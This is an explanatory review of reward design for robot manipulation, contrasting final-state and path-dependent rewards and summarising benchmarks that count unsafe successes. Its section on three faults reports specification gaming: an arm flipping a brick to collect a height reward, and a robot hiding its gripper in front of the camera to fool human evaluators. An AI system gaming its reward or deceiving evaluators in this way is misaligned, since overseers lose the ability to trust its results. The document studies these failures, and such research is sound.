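# Reward specification for robot manipulation: final-state versus path-dependent goals

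## Rewards, end states and paths in robot manipulation

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program scores each attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the score. Researchers use it to train robots in manipulation, which means grasping, placing, opening and fitting objects with an arm and a gripper. Reward specification is the choice of what the score measures. In manipulation, it usually measures the result. For example, an attempt scores one if the peg is in the hole or the drawer is shut when the attempt ends, and zero otherwise.

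In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) define a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it. For example, someone who wants a robot to put a peg in a hole may also care how hard the arm pushes or what the gripper knocks over on the way. A score based only on the final arrangement of the objects may not reflect these things.

### The vocabulary, for a robot arm

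The state is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at one instant, including joint angles, object positions and the forces between them. A robot observes only part of it. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the learning algorithm treats several colour camera images and the robot's sensing of its own body as the state. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can give good evidence of an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with other things uncertain.

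An action is a command for the next fraction of a second. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, for safe manipulation. It controls a simulated seven-joint Franka Panda arm with eight numbers, fifteen times a second. Seven of the numbers are target positions for the joints, and the eighth opens or closes the gripper. Other designs specify how the gripper should move instead of setting joint positions. In *VE2VF* (2026), which trains real arms on tasks with a lot of contact, each action is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation.

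The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Running the policy for one attempt produces a trajectory, or path, which is the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ..., s_T, where s_T is the last state. At fifteen commands a second, a twenty-second attempt contains three hundred actions and as many changes of state.

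At each step the robot may also collect a reward, r. The return adds the rewards up over the attempt:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over everything that can vary between attempts. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) gives the same objective for manipulation. A discount factor below 1 favours speed. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

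A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, typically success. In *VE2VF*, a learned success classifier checks the current state and triggers a positive reward only when the task is complete. Sparse rewards are the norm on real robots, according to *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains why they make learning slow. All failed attempts have the same total reward, so until the robot first succeeds, the reward doesn't show which failures came close. After a success, the algorithm still has to work out which part of the attempt led to it.

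Dense rewards give a graded signal at most or all steps. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Knowledge for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) computes its reward from the distance and angle between the gripper and the point it should grasp. *DenseReward* (2026) uses a learned reward model that scores progress between 0 and 1 after every five actions. The training program combines this score with the simulator's sparse reward for success.

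### When a reward arrives and what it measures

The terms "sparse" and "dense" describe when a reward is given, not what it is computed from, and these two properties are easy to confuse.

A reward given only once, at the end of a run, can still depend on every moment of that run. *RLMM-Flow* (2026), a method for robots with an arm on a moving base, counts a run as a success only if the gripper finishes within 4 cm and 20 degrees of its target and the whole executed trajectory is free of collisions and of violations of the robot's dynamic limits. A robot that clips a table two seconds in and then reaches the target perfectly has failed. The work uses this criterion for evaluation, but it could also serve, unchanged, as an extremely sparse training reward.

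Murphy describes a common reward that arrives at every step and measures how closely the current camera image resembles a description of the goal. Two different paths will usually earn different returns because they pass through different scenes, but the return measures only closeness to the goal. If a gentle approach and a rough one produce the same images, they earn the same return.

A designer who wants gentle behaviour does not necessarily need a reward at every step, and adding a dense progress signal does not by itself account for how the robot performs the task. Judging the whole path requires some record of it. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, action and next state, so it can judge the whole path only if the state includes that record.

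A final-state reward depends only on the final state, s_T. A goal is path-dependent if two attempts that end in the same measured state can satisfy it to different degrees.

The word "measured" matters in that definition because a test can miss part of the physical end state. The benchmark *ManipScope* (2026) has a fairly thorough test for placing an object, which checks the object's location relative to its target, whether the gripper has let go, whether the object touches its support, and whether it is nearly still (below 0.08 m/s and 1 radian per second). A scratch on the table is also part of the physical end state, but this test would miss it. If a designer adds a close-up photograph of the table, the scratch counts as part of the measured end state instead of the path. No final inspection can detect a hard shove that left no mark.

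Designers also choose which moment counts as the end. *ManipScope* records success as soon as its condition holds. An orange dropped onto a plate from too high can meet such a condition briefly and then roll off, so Luo and colleagues run their simulation for five more seconds with the robot held still, then inspect the scene again.

### Kinds of path requirement

Some goals require steps to happen in a particular order. In several *ManipScope* tasks, the robot must put an object in place and then press a bell while the object is still there. Pressing the bell too early could leave an identical final scene. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which order matters for safety. The robot is told to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can for support. If the robot moves the can first, the bottle falls, but the can still reaches the plate and an ordinary goal check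 passes. Their test compares the moment when moving the can could first upset the bottle with the moment when the bottle no longer depends on the can. The run is in violation if the robot commits to the move before it has dealt with the bottle. However, it is easy to prescribe order where the goal does not require it. In *RobotWorld*, a benchmark of 84 simulated robot tasks, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) impose order only where the goal needs it. They note that a required final order of blocks in a stack does not necessarily determine the order in which the robot picks them up.

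Other goals include a condition that must hold for all or part of the task. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which pairs simulated manipulation tasks with real ones, includes requirements such as keeping an object supported during execution. In one *RobotWorld* task, a flying robot must steady a hanging load and meet all the stability limits simultaneously for at least the final two seconds. If it breaks any limit, the timer resets to zero.

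Logically, forbidding an event is the same kind of requirement as demanding that a condition always hold, since "always upright" means "never tipped over". *SafeStage* covers both with one formula, which reports a violation if the safety condition fails at any instant in the relevant interval. In practice, a standing condition needs a sensor that can follow it the whole time, while a forbidden event needs a definition, which can get complicated for contact. The gripper has to touch the object it carries, but that object may have to stay clear of a nearby pair of glasses, and *SafeStage* counts a touch only if it exceeds 0.1 newtons and lasts for several frames. Later good behaviour does not repair a forbidden event. When a *RobotWorld* driving task requires reverse entry without crossing a boundary, a correct final parking position cannot make up for a crossing on the way in.

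Manner covers force, speed and smoothness, and a robot can meet requirements on these to varying degrees. Force can build up even when no command specifies it. Many arms take position targets, which a low-level controller turns into torques. In the version that Gao and colleagues describe in their survey, the main term is a stiffness multiplied by the gap between the desired and actual joint angles. If a peg catches on the rim of a hole while its target position lies inside, the gap remains and the controller keeps pushing, with more force at higher stiffness. Gao and colleagues also note that the usual success tests capture the states a robot achieved rather than its timing or the quality of its motion.

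The remaining kind of requirement concerns how the robot caused the result. *LLM4Robot-Bench* restricts which actions and tools a robot may use. Some checks in *ManipScope* can register a success when the gripper has grabbed a second object along with the right one, because the target still ends up where it should. Retries also belong in this category, and Gao and colleagues warn that a 90% success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90% at the first attempt. Cause is probably the hardest of these requirements to judge from a single trajectory. The trajectory shows any failed tries, but a lucky first try may look exactly like a skilled one, and only repeated trials can tell them apart.

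### Four ways to insert a peg

Peg insertion, a standard assembly task, combines several of these requirements. An arm has to push a peg into a hole in a workpiece, and the finish on the workpiece's top surface should stay unmarked. In each of four hypothetical attempts, the peg ends fully inserted, with the gripper open and the arm at rest.

| Path | What happens on the way | Requirement it breaks |
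|---|---|---|
| Gentle | The peg meets the rim lightly, the arm corrects its angle, and the peg slides in | None |
| Forced | The peg arrives off-centre and the arm pushes until it goes in | Manner: too much force |
| Dragged | The peg lands beside the hole and scrapes across the finished surface until it drops in | Forbidden event: contact with the finish |
| Lucky | The arm jabs around the hole, misses many times, and one jab happens to fit | Cause: chance rather than control |

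An undiscounted final-state reward of 1 for a fully inserted peg gives all four attempts the same return. Discounting separates them only by how long they took. If the forced insertion takes 15 steps and the gentle one 17, Murphy's figures apply directly, and the forced insertion has the higher return, 0.86 to 0.84. The lucky attempt also loses return because its misses took time, but it would have lost none if the first jab had gone in.

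Whether any of this is a fault depends on the goal. A scrape doesn't matter on a rough casting, and sliding the peg around may be a sensible way to find the hole by touch. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) defines a specification as underspecified, relative to a behaviour someone wants, if other behaviours would also be optimal under it. By this definition, "peg fully inserted" is underspecified for someone who wants a gentle path but adequate for someone who only wants the peg in the hole.

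Designers still have good reasons to test the end state. One look at the finished scene is often enough, with no force sensor or log of the run. Rewards that guide the robot step by step take a long time to design and transfer poorly to new tasks, which is why *VE2VF* uses a plain success classifier. An end-state test also leaves the robot free to find its own method. Yang and colleagues check physical outcomes rather than agreement with a reference sequence of actions, so that different strategies can succeed, and they add conditions on the path when a task requires them. Rani and colleagues describe the danger of overspecification, where needless detail shrinks the set of optimal policies and may rule out a creative solution. In Rani and colleagues' user study, participants without AI expertise also strongly preferred setting goals to writing reward functions, although they were about equally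 good at both.

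## What a final-state reward cannot tell apart

The four peg insertions tie because of how the return adds up, and the same tie appears in every task with a final-state reward. Suppose an attempt takes T steps. The robot collects nothing until the end, when it receives the final-state reward R(s_T). Every other term in the return is zero, which leaves

G = γᵀ R(s_T)

The right-hand side contains the length of the attempt and its final state, but not the states and actions in between. Two attempts that take the same number of steps and finish in the same state therefore have equal returns, no matter how much harder the robot pushed in one of them.

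The same argument applies to policies as well as single attempts. Under a final-state reward, a policy's expected return depends only on which final states it reaches, how often and how soon. Two policies that match in these respects have the same expected return, even if one of them scrapes the workpiece in every run. Expected return does reflect reliability, so at equal speed, a rough policy that jams the peg one time in five scores lower than a gentle policy that never jams it.

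Among policies that earn the same reward, a learning algorithm tends to settle on whichever is easiest to find, because it can only reinforce successes that occur. Say the robot's early, nearly random attempts force the peg in once in 50 tries and slide it in gently once in 1,000. The algorithm then reinforces twenty forced successes for each gentle one, which shifts the policy towards forcing. Once forcing works every time, the gentle method brings no extra return, so the reward does not push the policy towards it. If training starts from gentle demonstrations, gentle successes will probably come first, and the policy may settle on the gentle method instead.

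In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that how often the initial policy reached the goal was a robust early indicator of whether learning would succeed. This is some evidence that much depends on these early attempts, though it concerns whether a robot learns at all rather than which path it learns. Both depend on what the robot happens to find first.

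A denser reward does not necessarily separate the paths. Potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning, assigns each state a number φ(s), such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal, and adds γφ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t) to the reward at every step. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel, since the γφ(s₁) added at the first step is subtracted at the second. This leaves γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀), which again depends only on where the attempt started, where it ended and how long it took. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds this kind of shaping to a binary success signal for real-world manipulation because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and so avoids introducing reward hacking. But this also means that if a forced insertion was optimal before shaping, it is still optimal afterwards, although shaping may change which path the robot finds first.

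Binary success rewards are still common. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) ends each attempt when the task succeeds or time runs out, then assigns a single reward of 0 or 1. *OHP-RL* (2026) also uses a binary success reward, for a real Franka arm that presses a bell, pushes a ball and moves a sandbag. The policy receives force and torque readings from the gripper, so it has information about how roughly it handles objects, but the reward does not depend on this. A person can also take over the arm during training, which provides another way to guide how the policy performs the task.

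### What discounting does to the tie

Insertions of 15 and 17 steps differ only slightly in discounted return, but the ratio between two returns grows with the difference in length. Suppose the forced insertion takes 60 steps and the gentle one takes 100, or three and five seconds at twenty commands a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the forced insertion has a return of 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, and the gentle one has a return of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The reward therefore favours the rougher insertion by a factor of about one and a half because it is faster.

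A gap that large can favor the forced method even when it is much less reliable. If the gentle method always works, its expected return is 0.37. A forced method that fails 30% of the time, and earns nothing when it fails, has an expected return of about 0.38. The two methods break even when forcing succeeds about 67% of the time.

Other ways of paying for success also favour speed, to different degrees:

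| Reward | Forced, 60 steps | Gentle, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the end, no discounting | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at the end, discount factor 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1 at the end, discount factor 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| −1 per step until success, no discounting | −60 | −100 |
| 1 per step with the peg in, 600-step attempt, no discounting | 540 | 500 |

A discount factor closer to 1 narrows the gap, and a factor of exactly 1 restores the tie, but even then the robot earns no extra reward for being gentle.

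Vasan and colleagues use a reward of −1 per step and argue that it matches the designer's goal well, because many robot tasks are about reaching a goal state as soon as possible. For those tasks, the pressure towards speed is correct. It becomes a problem when the quick route is rough and the designer wants to avoid roughness.

*π*0.6* (2025), a VLA that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes, learns from a similar reward with a large penalty for failure. The penalty makes unreliable forcing score much worse. If it were 1,000, for example, the 60-step forced insertion would have to fail less than about 4% of the time to outscore a gentle one that always works. A reliable forced insertion would still score higher, because the reward doesn't measure force.

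The training method behind *π*0.6* provides another way to teach the robot how to carry out a task. It uses a learned estimate of the steps remaining until success to mark each action in the training data as better or worse than a threshold. When a person takes over to correct the robot, however, the method marks the person's actions as good regardless of the estimate. Someone who guides the peg gently can therefore teach the robot to be gentle, even though the reward omits gentleness. The scope for this is fairly narrow, since *π*0.6* describes corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and help with exploration rather than to refine subtle aspects of behaviour.

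### Three faults with different repairs

When a robot earns a success reward but the designer is unhappy with the result, the robot may have taken a bad path, the reward may misdescribe the desired state, or the system may observe that state incorrectly.

A simulated arm that flipped a Lego brick is a widely repeated example of a wrongly described goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, say that the arm had to put a red brick on top of a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm turned the red brick over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the bricks. Their wording suggests that the reward increased with height and represented the whole goal.

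In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a fixed reward of 0.25 whenever the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that the arm must then be holding it. They gave a separate reward of 1 when the bricks were stacked. The program measured height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm got the 0.25 by flipping the brick. The faulty test was for an intermediate state, "brick held", and not for the final stacked state.

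Still, any end-state test could contain this mistake, and it can be fixed by checking a single snapshot, without knowing the path. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also checking that the red brick's top face is above its bottom face, and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick.

In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, a robot that only appeared to grasp an object fooled human evaluators, even though they watched short clips of its motion rather than just a final image. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained a reward model on their choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, explains that the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object. The evaluators understood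 what grasping was but had a poor view, so OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge.

Only the forced peg is strictly a problem of paths, because the peg really is in the hole and the test correctly detects it. An inspector who saw the final scene perfectly and knew what the designer wanted it to look like would reject the flipped brick and the hovering gripper, but would pass a forced peg that had left no mark.

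Real cases can combine these faults. The standard simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues adapted include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. They removed it because a person watching the robot cannot see torque directly. Torque during the movement is part of the path, but someone could miss it even after watching the whole run. A designer may therefore need a force sensor as well as a record of the run to catch a forced insertion.

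### Path faults with and without a trace

Damage done during a task often remains visible in the final state. A more thorough final-state test can check for a spill beside a cup or a bent connector pin. With such a test, the dragged insertion would earn less reward than the gentle one.

This repair has practical limits. The designer has to anticipate each kind of damage. The test needs an image from before the attempt, since a scratch may already have been there. A real robot gets the lower reward only after it has scraped the workpiece, so each such attempt may ruin one. A penalty for a visible spill can teach the robot to wipe up afterwards instead of pouring carefully, which may be fine with water but not with acid. Some traces are physically present but hard to find, such as strain in a solder joint that looks sound.

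Other faults leave no trace in the final scene, so pointing more cameras at it won't reveal them. An arm that swings past a worker's head at full speed and stops in the right place produces the same final scene as one that waited for the worker to move. The final scene can also be the same whether a robot switches off the power before removing a cover, as it should, or afterward.

A designer can sometimes make a fault leave a trace when it otherwise wouldn't. Shipping companies, for example, mark crates with shock labels that change colour if someone drops the crate. Similarly, a force sensor can store its highest reading during a peg insertion. A reward computed at the end could use that reading, but the designer would then be measuring the path.

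### The case for rewarding the result

Rewarding intermediate steps also causes problems, several of which occurred in the Lego experiment. Besides flipping the brick, the arm sometimes learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In other runs it held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

With only the stacking reward, the arm never found the full solution when every attempt began with both bricks on the table. When Popov and colleagues instead started attempts at points along an earlier controller's successful runs, the final reward was enough in every training run. The flipped brick is therefore stronger evidence against careless intermediate rewards than against final-state rewards. Vasan and colleagues found that their time-to-goal reward led to better policies than dense rewards did, and that these policies could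 score higher even when measured by the dense rewards. With constant negative rewards, they trained camera-based policies from scratch on four real robot platforms within two to three hours.

*What, not how* (Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues, 2020) took the idea further by leaving the hardest step of a task out of the reward. A Sawyer arm had to pick up a loose peg from a basket with sloping sides and insert the peg's tip, a six-cornered star, into a matching hole. A dropped peg came to rest in one of two orientations, and only one fitted. The controller could move the gripper in three directions, turn it about the vertical axis and open or close it, but it could not roll a held peg about the peg's long axis to correct a wrong orientation.

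The main reward was 1 for each step with the peg in the hole and 0 otherwise, and none of the rewards included a term for the roll. The robot made its first insertion after 5,000 attempts, or nearly five days. After 21,000 attempts over nearly 21 days, it succeeded 85% of the time when the peg started in the correct orientation and 73% when it did not. A new policy that also learned from that run's stored data reached 90% from either orientation.

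The robot found two ways to turn the peg. In one, it picked up the peg, dropped it (preferably on a slope, where it was more likely to flip) and grasped it again, repeating this if necessary. In the other, it poked the star-shaped tip until the peg rolled over. Vezzani and colleagues had not considered either method when they designed the task. A reward that penalised letting go of the peg would have discouraged the method that worked best.

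This is good evidence that a robot can discover a necessary step that its designers never described, but weaker evidence that a success reward is sufficient, because training also used rewards for six simpler skills: reaching the peg, opening the gripper, grasping, lifting, moving the peg near the hole and aligning its long axis. A learned scheduler switched between these skills and the insertion task to gather useful experience.

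For comparison, Vezzani and colleagues averaged the six skill rewards and the insertion reward into one score and trained with a different algorithm. The real robot made no insertions in ten days of training. But the averaged score had no term for the roll either, and it did not limit how the robot did the task. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to explore than about whether path requirements hinder a robot. Each kind of training also had only one run on the real robot, which is enough to show that the strategy can emerge but not to estimate how often it would.

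The experiment also limited the path, but outside the reward formula. To prevent damage, an attempt ended early if the force reading at the wrist exceeded 15 newtons along any main axis. The robot earned reward for every step with the peg in the hole, so when an attempt ended early, it lost any reward it might have earned later. Poking sometimes triggered this limit, and the robot gradually switched from poking to dropping. Poking was also generally slower, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change was due to the force limit. Christiano and colleagues had found in their own work that the conditions for ending an attempt carry information about the task even when the robot cannot observe the reward, so they removed attempts of variable length.

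Dropping the object was acceptable partly because it was a 3D-printed peg that fell into a basket. If it had been a glass vial, the same policy could have earned the same reward whenever the vial survived. The method also depends partly on chance, and the success rates count an insertion after one drop the same as one after six. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. Move 37, the Go program AlphaGo's surprising and pivotal move against Lee Sedol, is at the desirable end, and the flipped Lego brick is at the other. They say there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds. Dropping an object could belong at either end, depending on what the object is.

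## How often successful runs break path requirements

Several benchmarks from 2026 score a robot's path separately from its result, so researchers can count the attempts that would earn a full final-state reward even though the robot did something unacceptable on the way.

These benchmarks run mainly in simulators. One program checks whether the robot reached the goal, and another, called a monitor, checks safety conditions during the run. A run can pass or fail each check independently, so there are four possible outcomes.

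| | Broke no condition | Broke a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | Safe success | Unsafe success |
| Missed the goal | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |

In the notation of Luo and colleagues, Sᵢ is 1 if run i reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if the run breaks a condition and 0 otherwise. Over N runs, the success rate (SR) is the average of Sᵢ and the violation rate (VR) is the average of Vᵢ. The safe success rate (SSR) and the unsafe success rate (USR) are

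SSR = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

USR = (1/N) Σ SᵢVᵢ

Every success is either safe or unsafe, so the success rate (SR) is the sum of the safe success rate (SSR) and the unsafe success rate (USR). Training with an undiscounted reward of 1 for success aims to raise SR, which a policy can do by raising either SSR or USR. The unsafe share of successes, USR/SR, can be large even when USR is small, because a robot that rarely succeeds may be unsafe nearly every time it does.

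### How many successes are unsafe

Luo and colleagues gave each of the 97 tasks in *SafeStage* a direct but unsafe solution and at least one safe one. In 27 tasks the hazard is there at the start, such as a bottle resting on a coffee can. In 40 it arises during the movement, as when the robot carries a dumbbell near a pair of glasses. In the other 30, the robot can meet the goal but leave something unstable, such as a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf.

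Four policies attempted each task 30 times, without training on the benchmark. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are VLAs, while DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy also predict future states of the scene. Given an ordinary instruction, the policies reached the goal in 33.7% of runs and did so safely in 9.8%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe.

| When the hazard arises | Tasks | Success rate | Safe success rate | Unsafe share of successes |
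|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target moves | 27 | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
| During the movement | 40 | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| After the goal is reached | 30 | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |
| All tasks | 97 | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% |

The 30 tasks with hazards after the goal concern the final state, so a closer inspection of the finished scene could catch those violations. In the other 67 tasks, about 64% of successes were unsafe. Some of these violations, such as knocking over a bottle, also leave a trace in the finished scene.

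The monitor reads object positions, contacts and speeds directly from the simulator, which the policies cannot do. To test its verdicts, Luo and colleagues asked people to judge videos of 240 runs. People agreed with 96% of the monitor's unsafe verdicts, and the monitor caught 99% of the runs that people called unsafe. This is good evidence that the monitor is accurate for visible failures, such as a toppled stack of cans, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for light or brief contact, which people may not be able to see in a video.

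A second benchmark, *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a much lower headline figure. It tests policies on 200 simulated household tasks from six families. Each safety condition is written in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". In the jar tasks, for instance, the jar must stay on the table until it is closed, and it must never fall to the floor or tip by more than 30 degrees. Software turns each condition into a small state machine that updates at every simulation step. If the robot lifts an open jar, the machine enters a reject state and stays there, but the run continues, so the robot can still succeed.

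Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs (π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and SmolVLA) using only demonstrations that were both successful and safe. Even so, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a safety condition, depending on the policy. Policies with similar success rates also differed in safety. π0 succeeded in 32.0% of runs and π0.5 in 31.8%, but π0 broke a condition in 23.8% of all its runs, compared with 17.5% for π0.5.

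The range of 6% to 21% also hides large differences between the families. Adding up the published counts for the four fine-tuned policies, under the same conditions as their training, gives these totals:

| Task family | Main safety condition | Runs | Safe successes | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Knock over, drop or spill nothing | 660 | 395 | 0 |
| Cabinet | Harm nothing near the drawer | 420 | 3 | 6 |
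| Lid | Keep the container on the table until its lid is on | 360 | 12 | 22 |
| Stack | Topple nothing while unstacking | 336 | 36 | 33 |
| Jar | Keep the jar on the table until it is closed | 312 | 32 | 17 |
| Dusty | Never touch or drop the food | 312 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the successes, but none of the violations, came from the Clutter tasks. In the other five families, 79 of 163 successes (48%) were unsafe. Across models, the unsafe share ranged from 12 of 59 for π0.5 to 12 of 13 for SmolVLA, although SmolVLA's figure is based on very few successes.

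Seven policies, including three without fine-tuning, touched objects in about 4,000 Clutter runs without breaking a condition that the monitor checks. The reason is unclear. The tasks may be easy to do safely, or the limits may be generous. They allow a dry object to tilt by up to 45 degrees, and the monitor counts an object as dropped only when it is close to the floor.

Both groups of researchers built tasks in which a robot could succeed unsafely, and in *SafeStage* the unsafe solution is the direct one. The results show that unsafe success can be common when a task allows an unsafe shortcut, but the percentages don't estimate how often a robot would be unsafe in ordinary work.

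Simulated violation rates may not carry over to real robots either. Peng and colleagues compared three policies in 12 matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs in each. Across the settings, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success, and 0.09 for violations, so simulated violation rates barely predicted real ones. The monitor needs data from the simulator, so a human operator judged the real runs, and this difference in measurement may explain some of the mismatch.

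### Safety through inaction

Every safety condition in *ManiGuard* forbids something, so a robot that never moves has a violation rate of zero. It spills nothing, and it satisfies conditions such as "keep the jar on the table until it is closed" because Peng and colleagues do not require the robot to eventually close the jar.

This matters most for weak policies. Without fine-tuning, π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA broke no condition in 78% to 83% of their runs, but they almost never succeeded. In half to four-fifths of the runs without a violation, the robot never touched any object relevant to the task.

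Peng and colleagues therefore record when any part of the arm first touches a relevant object, and call the run "engaged" from then on. They ignore violations that come before this moment, on the grounds that the initial scene caused them. Every violation they count therefore belongs to an engaged run, and the violation rate splits into two factors:

VR = P(engaged) × P(violation | engaged)

The second factor is the violation rate among engaged runs. It can fall while the overall violation rate rises, as it did for two of the three policies tested before and after fine-tuning.

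| Policy | Engaged runs | Violations, all runs | Violations, engaged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original | 41.3% | 22.3% | 54.0% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| π0, original | 56.3% | 16.7% | 29.6% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| SmolVLA, original | 33.0% | 16.8% | 51.2% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 37.3% | 42.1% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the share of all runs in which SmolVLA broke a condition. This happened because the robot engaged with the tasks far more often. When it did engage, it broke a condition somewhat less often than before. Someone who works beside the robot may care about the total number of accidents, while someone choosing a training method needs to know whether the robot handles objects more safely.

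The correction is still incomplete, because a robot can touch an object without reaching the risky part of the task. A robot that touches the jar and then freezes counts as engaged and safe. The mix of tasks also affects the rate. Before fine-tuning, π0 broke a condition in 29.6% of its engaged runs and π0.5 in 54.0%, but much of that gap comes from the Clutter tasks, where no policy ever broke a condition. These tasks made up 143 of π0's 338 engaged runs. Without them, the rates are about 51% and 61%.

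*SafeStage* has a similar problem with GR00T N1.7, which had the lowest violation rate for final-state hazards (39%) but also the lowest overall success rate (10.6%). Luo and colleagues suggest that it may rarely have reached the stage of placing an object. Across the whole benchmark, about 79% of its successful runs were unsafe. Both benchmarks use the safe success rate as a main measure, and a robot that does nothing scores zero on it.

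### Whether instructions help

Luo and colleagues found that adding safety instructions did little to make successful runs safer. A general request to work safely raised the safe success rate only from 9.8% to 10.1%. Describing the specific hazard and the precaution it called for lowered the rate to 5.9%, and 73% of the runs that still succeeded were unsafe. The policies had no training on such instructions, and the longer wording may have confused them.

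Peng and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of three policies with the safety conditions included in the instruction. This helped in some tasks, but not reliably. In the jar tasks, plain-language wording raised the share of engaged runs that stayed safe by 11 to 13 percentage points for every policy. In the stacking tasks, it lowered that share for two of the three.

### Scoring quality from video

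A monitor needs a definition of each violation and access to object positions and contacts. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*) needs only a video and a description of the task. A process reward model (PRM), a learned model that estimates progress, gives each sampled moment a number p_t between 0 and 1, and the software calculates scores from the resulting curve.

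For successful runs, the main score is

SQS = 0.5 PPL + 0.3(1 − CRA) + 0.2(1 − STR)

SQS stands for Success Quality Score. PPL is the square of the highest progress reached, divided by the total amount progress rose and fell. CRA is how far progress falls below its previous best on average, relative to the highest progress reached. STR is the fraction of steps with almost no change in progress. SQS therefore rewards a robot for moving towards the goal without setbacks or pauses.

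The SQS formula has no term for force or damage, so it can score a forceful run above a gentle one. Suppose a robot forces a peg into a hole in one continuous push, so that estimated progress climbs steadily from 0 to 1. PPL is 1, CRA and STR are 0, and SQS is 1. A gentle robot meets the rim at a progress of 0.8, backs off to 0.7 to correct its angle, and then finishes. Progress has moved by 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2, so PPL is about 0.83. If CRA is 0.01 and the robot pauses for a fifth of the steps, SQS is about 0.87. The forced insertion scores higher, though a person comparing the two runs might prefer the gentle one.

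Liu and colleagues compared several progress models with human judgements. People marked 2,244 stretches of 700 robot videos as either progress towards the goal or movement away from it. The toolkit's default model matched the human label at 84% of the scored moments sampled from these videos, but it detected only 50% of regressions, compared with 92% of progress. Clumsy successes differ from clean ones in their regressions, so missing them can make clumsy runs look better than they were. The default model compares pairs of images, whereas another model, RoboMeter, uses a whole sequence. In a subset of cases where the meaning of a movement depended on earlier events, RoboMeter detected 90% of regressions and the default model detected 41%.

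The toolkit's estimates also came close to conventional success rates. Liu and colleagues counted a run as successful if its estimated progress ever reached 1, then compared the resulting success rates with those from *RoboDojo*, a benchmark with simulated and real tasks. The average error was 1.6 percentage points across 16 policies in simulation and 1.3 points across nine on real robots. Those errors are fairly large given that most policies had success rates below 10%, and mistakes on individual runs can cancel out in a policy's success rate. More importantly, agreement on success rates does not show that the quality score ranks successful runs correctly.

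Low success rates make the quality score (SQS) unreliable. On the real robots, GR00T N1.7 had the highest SQS of the nine policies, at 91.7, but it succeeded in only 0.63% of runs. For this reason, Liu and colleagues leave SQS out of one comparison on real robots.

### Conditions inside the success test

A benchmark can include path conditions in its definition of success instead of reporting them separately. *LLM4Robot-Bench* does this, so a robot that reaches the goal but breaks a process constraint fails the task. A success rate defined this way corresponds to SSR rather than SR. It is a suitable training target, but on its own it does not distinguish robots that cannot do the task from robots that do it in an unacceptable way, and these two problems need different fixes.

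*LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for factory tasks in which robots move parts to or from conveyors and carriers, under limits on time and placement accuracy. Although the paper's subtitle includes the word "process", the primary success measure checks a list of goal conditions at a fixed time at the end of the run, and the robot succeeds only if all of them hold.

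The process constraints are built into the task. A conveyor carries each part past the robot, and if the robot is too slow to pick one up, the required slot is empty at the end. The run then fails the final check, even though the check doesn't measure the delay. Narrower slots enforce accuracy in a similar way. When the destination moves, the part also has to stay in its carrier while it travels, so a precarious placement may fail before the final check.

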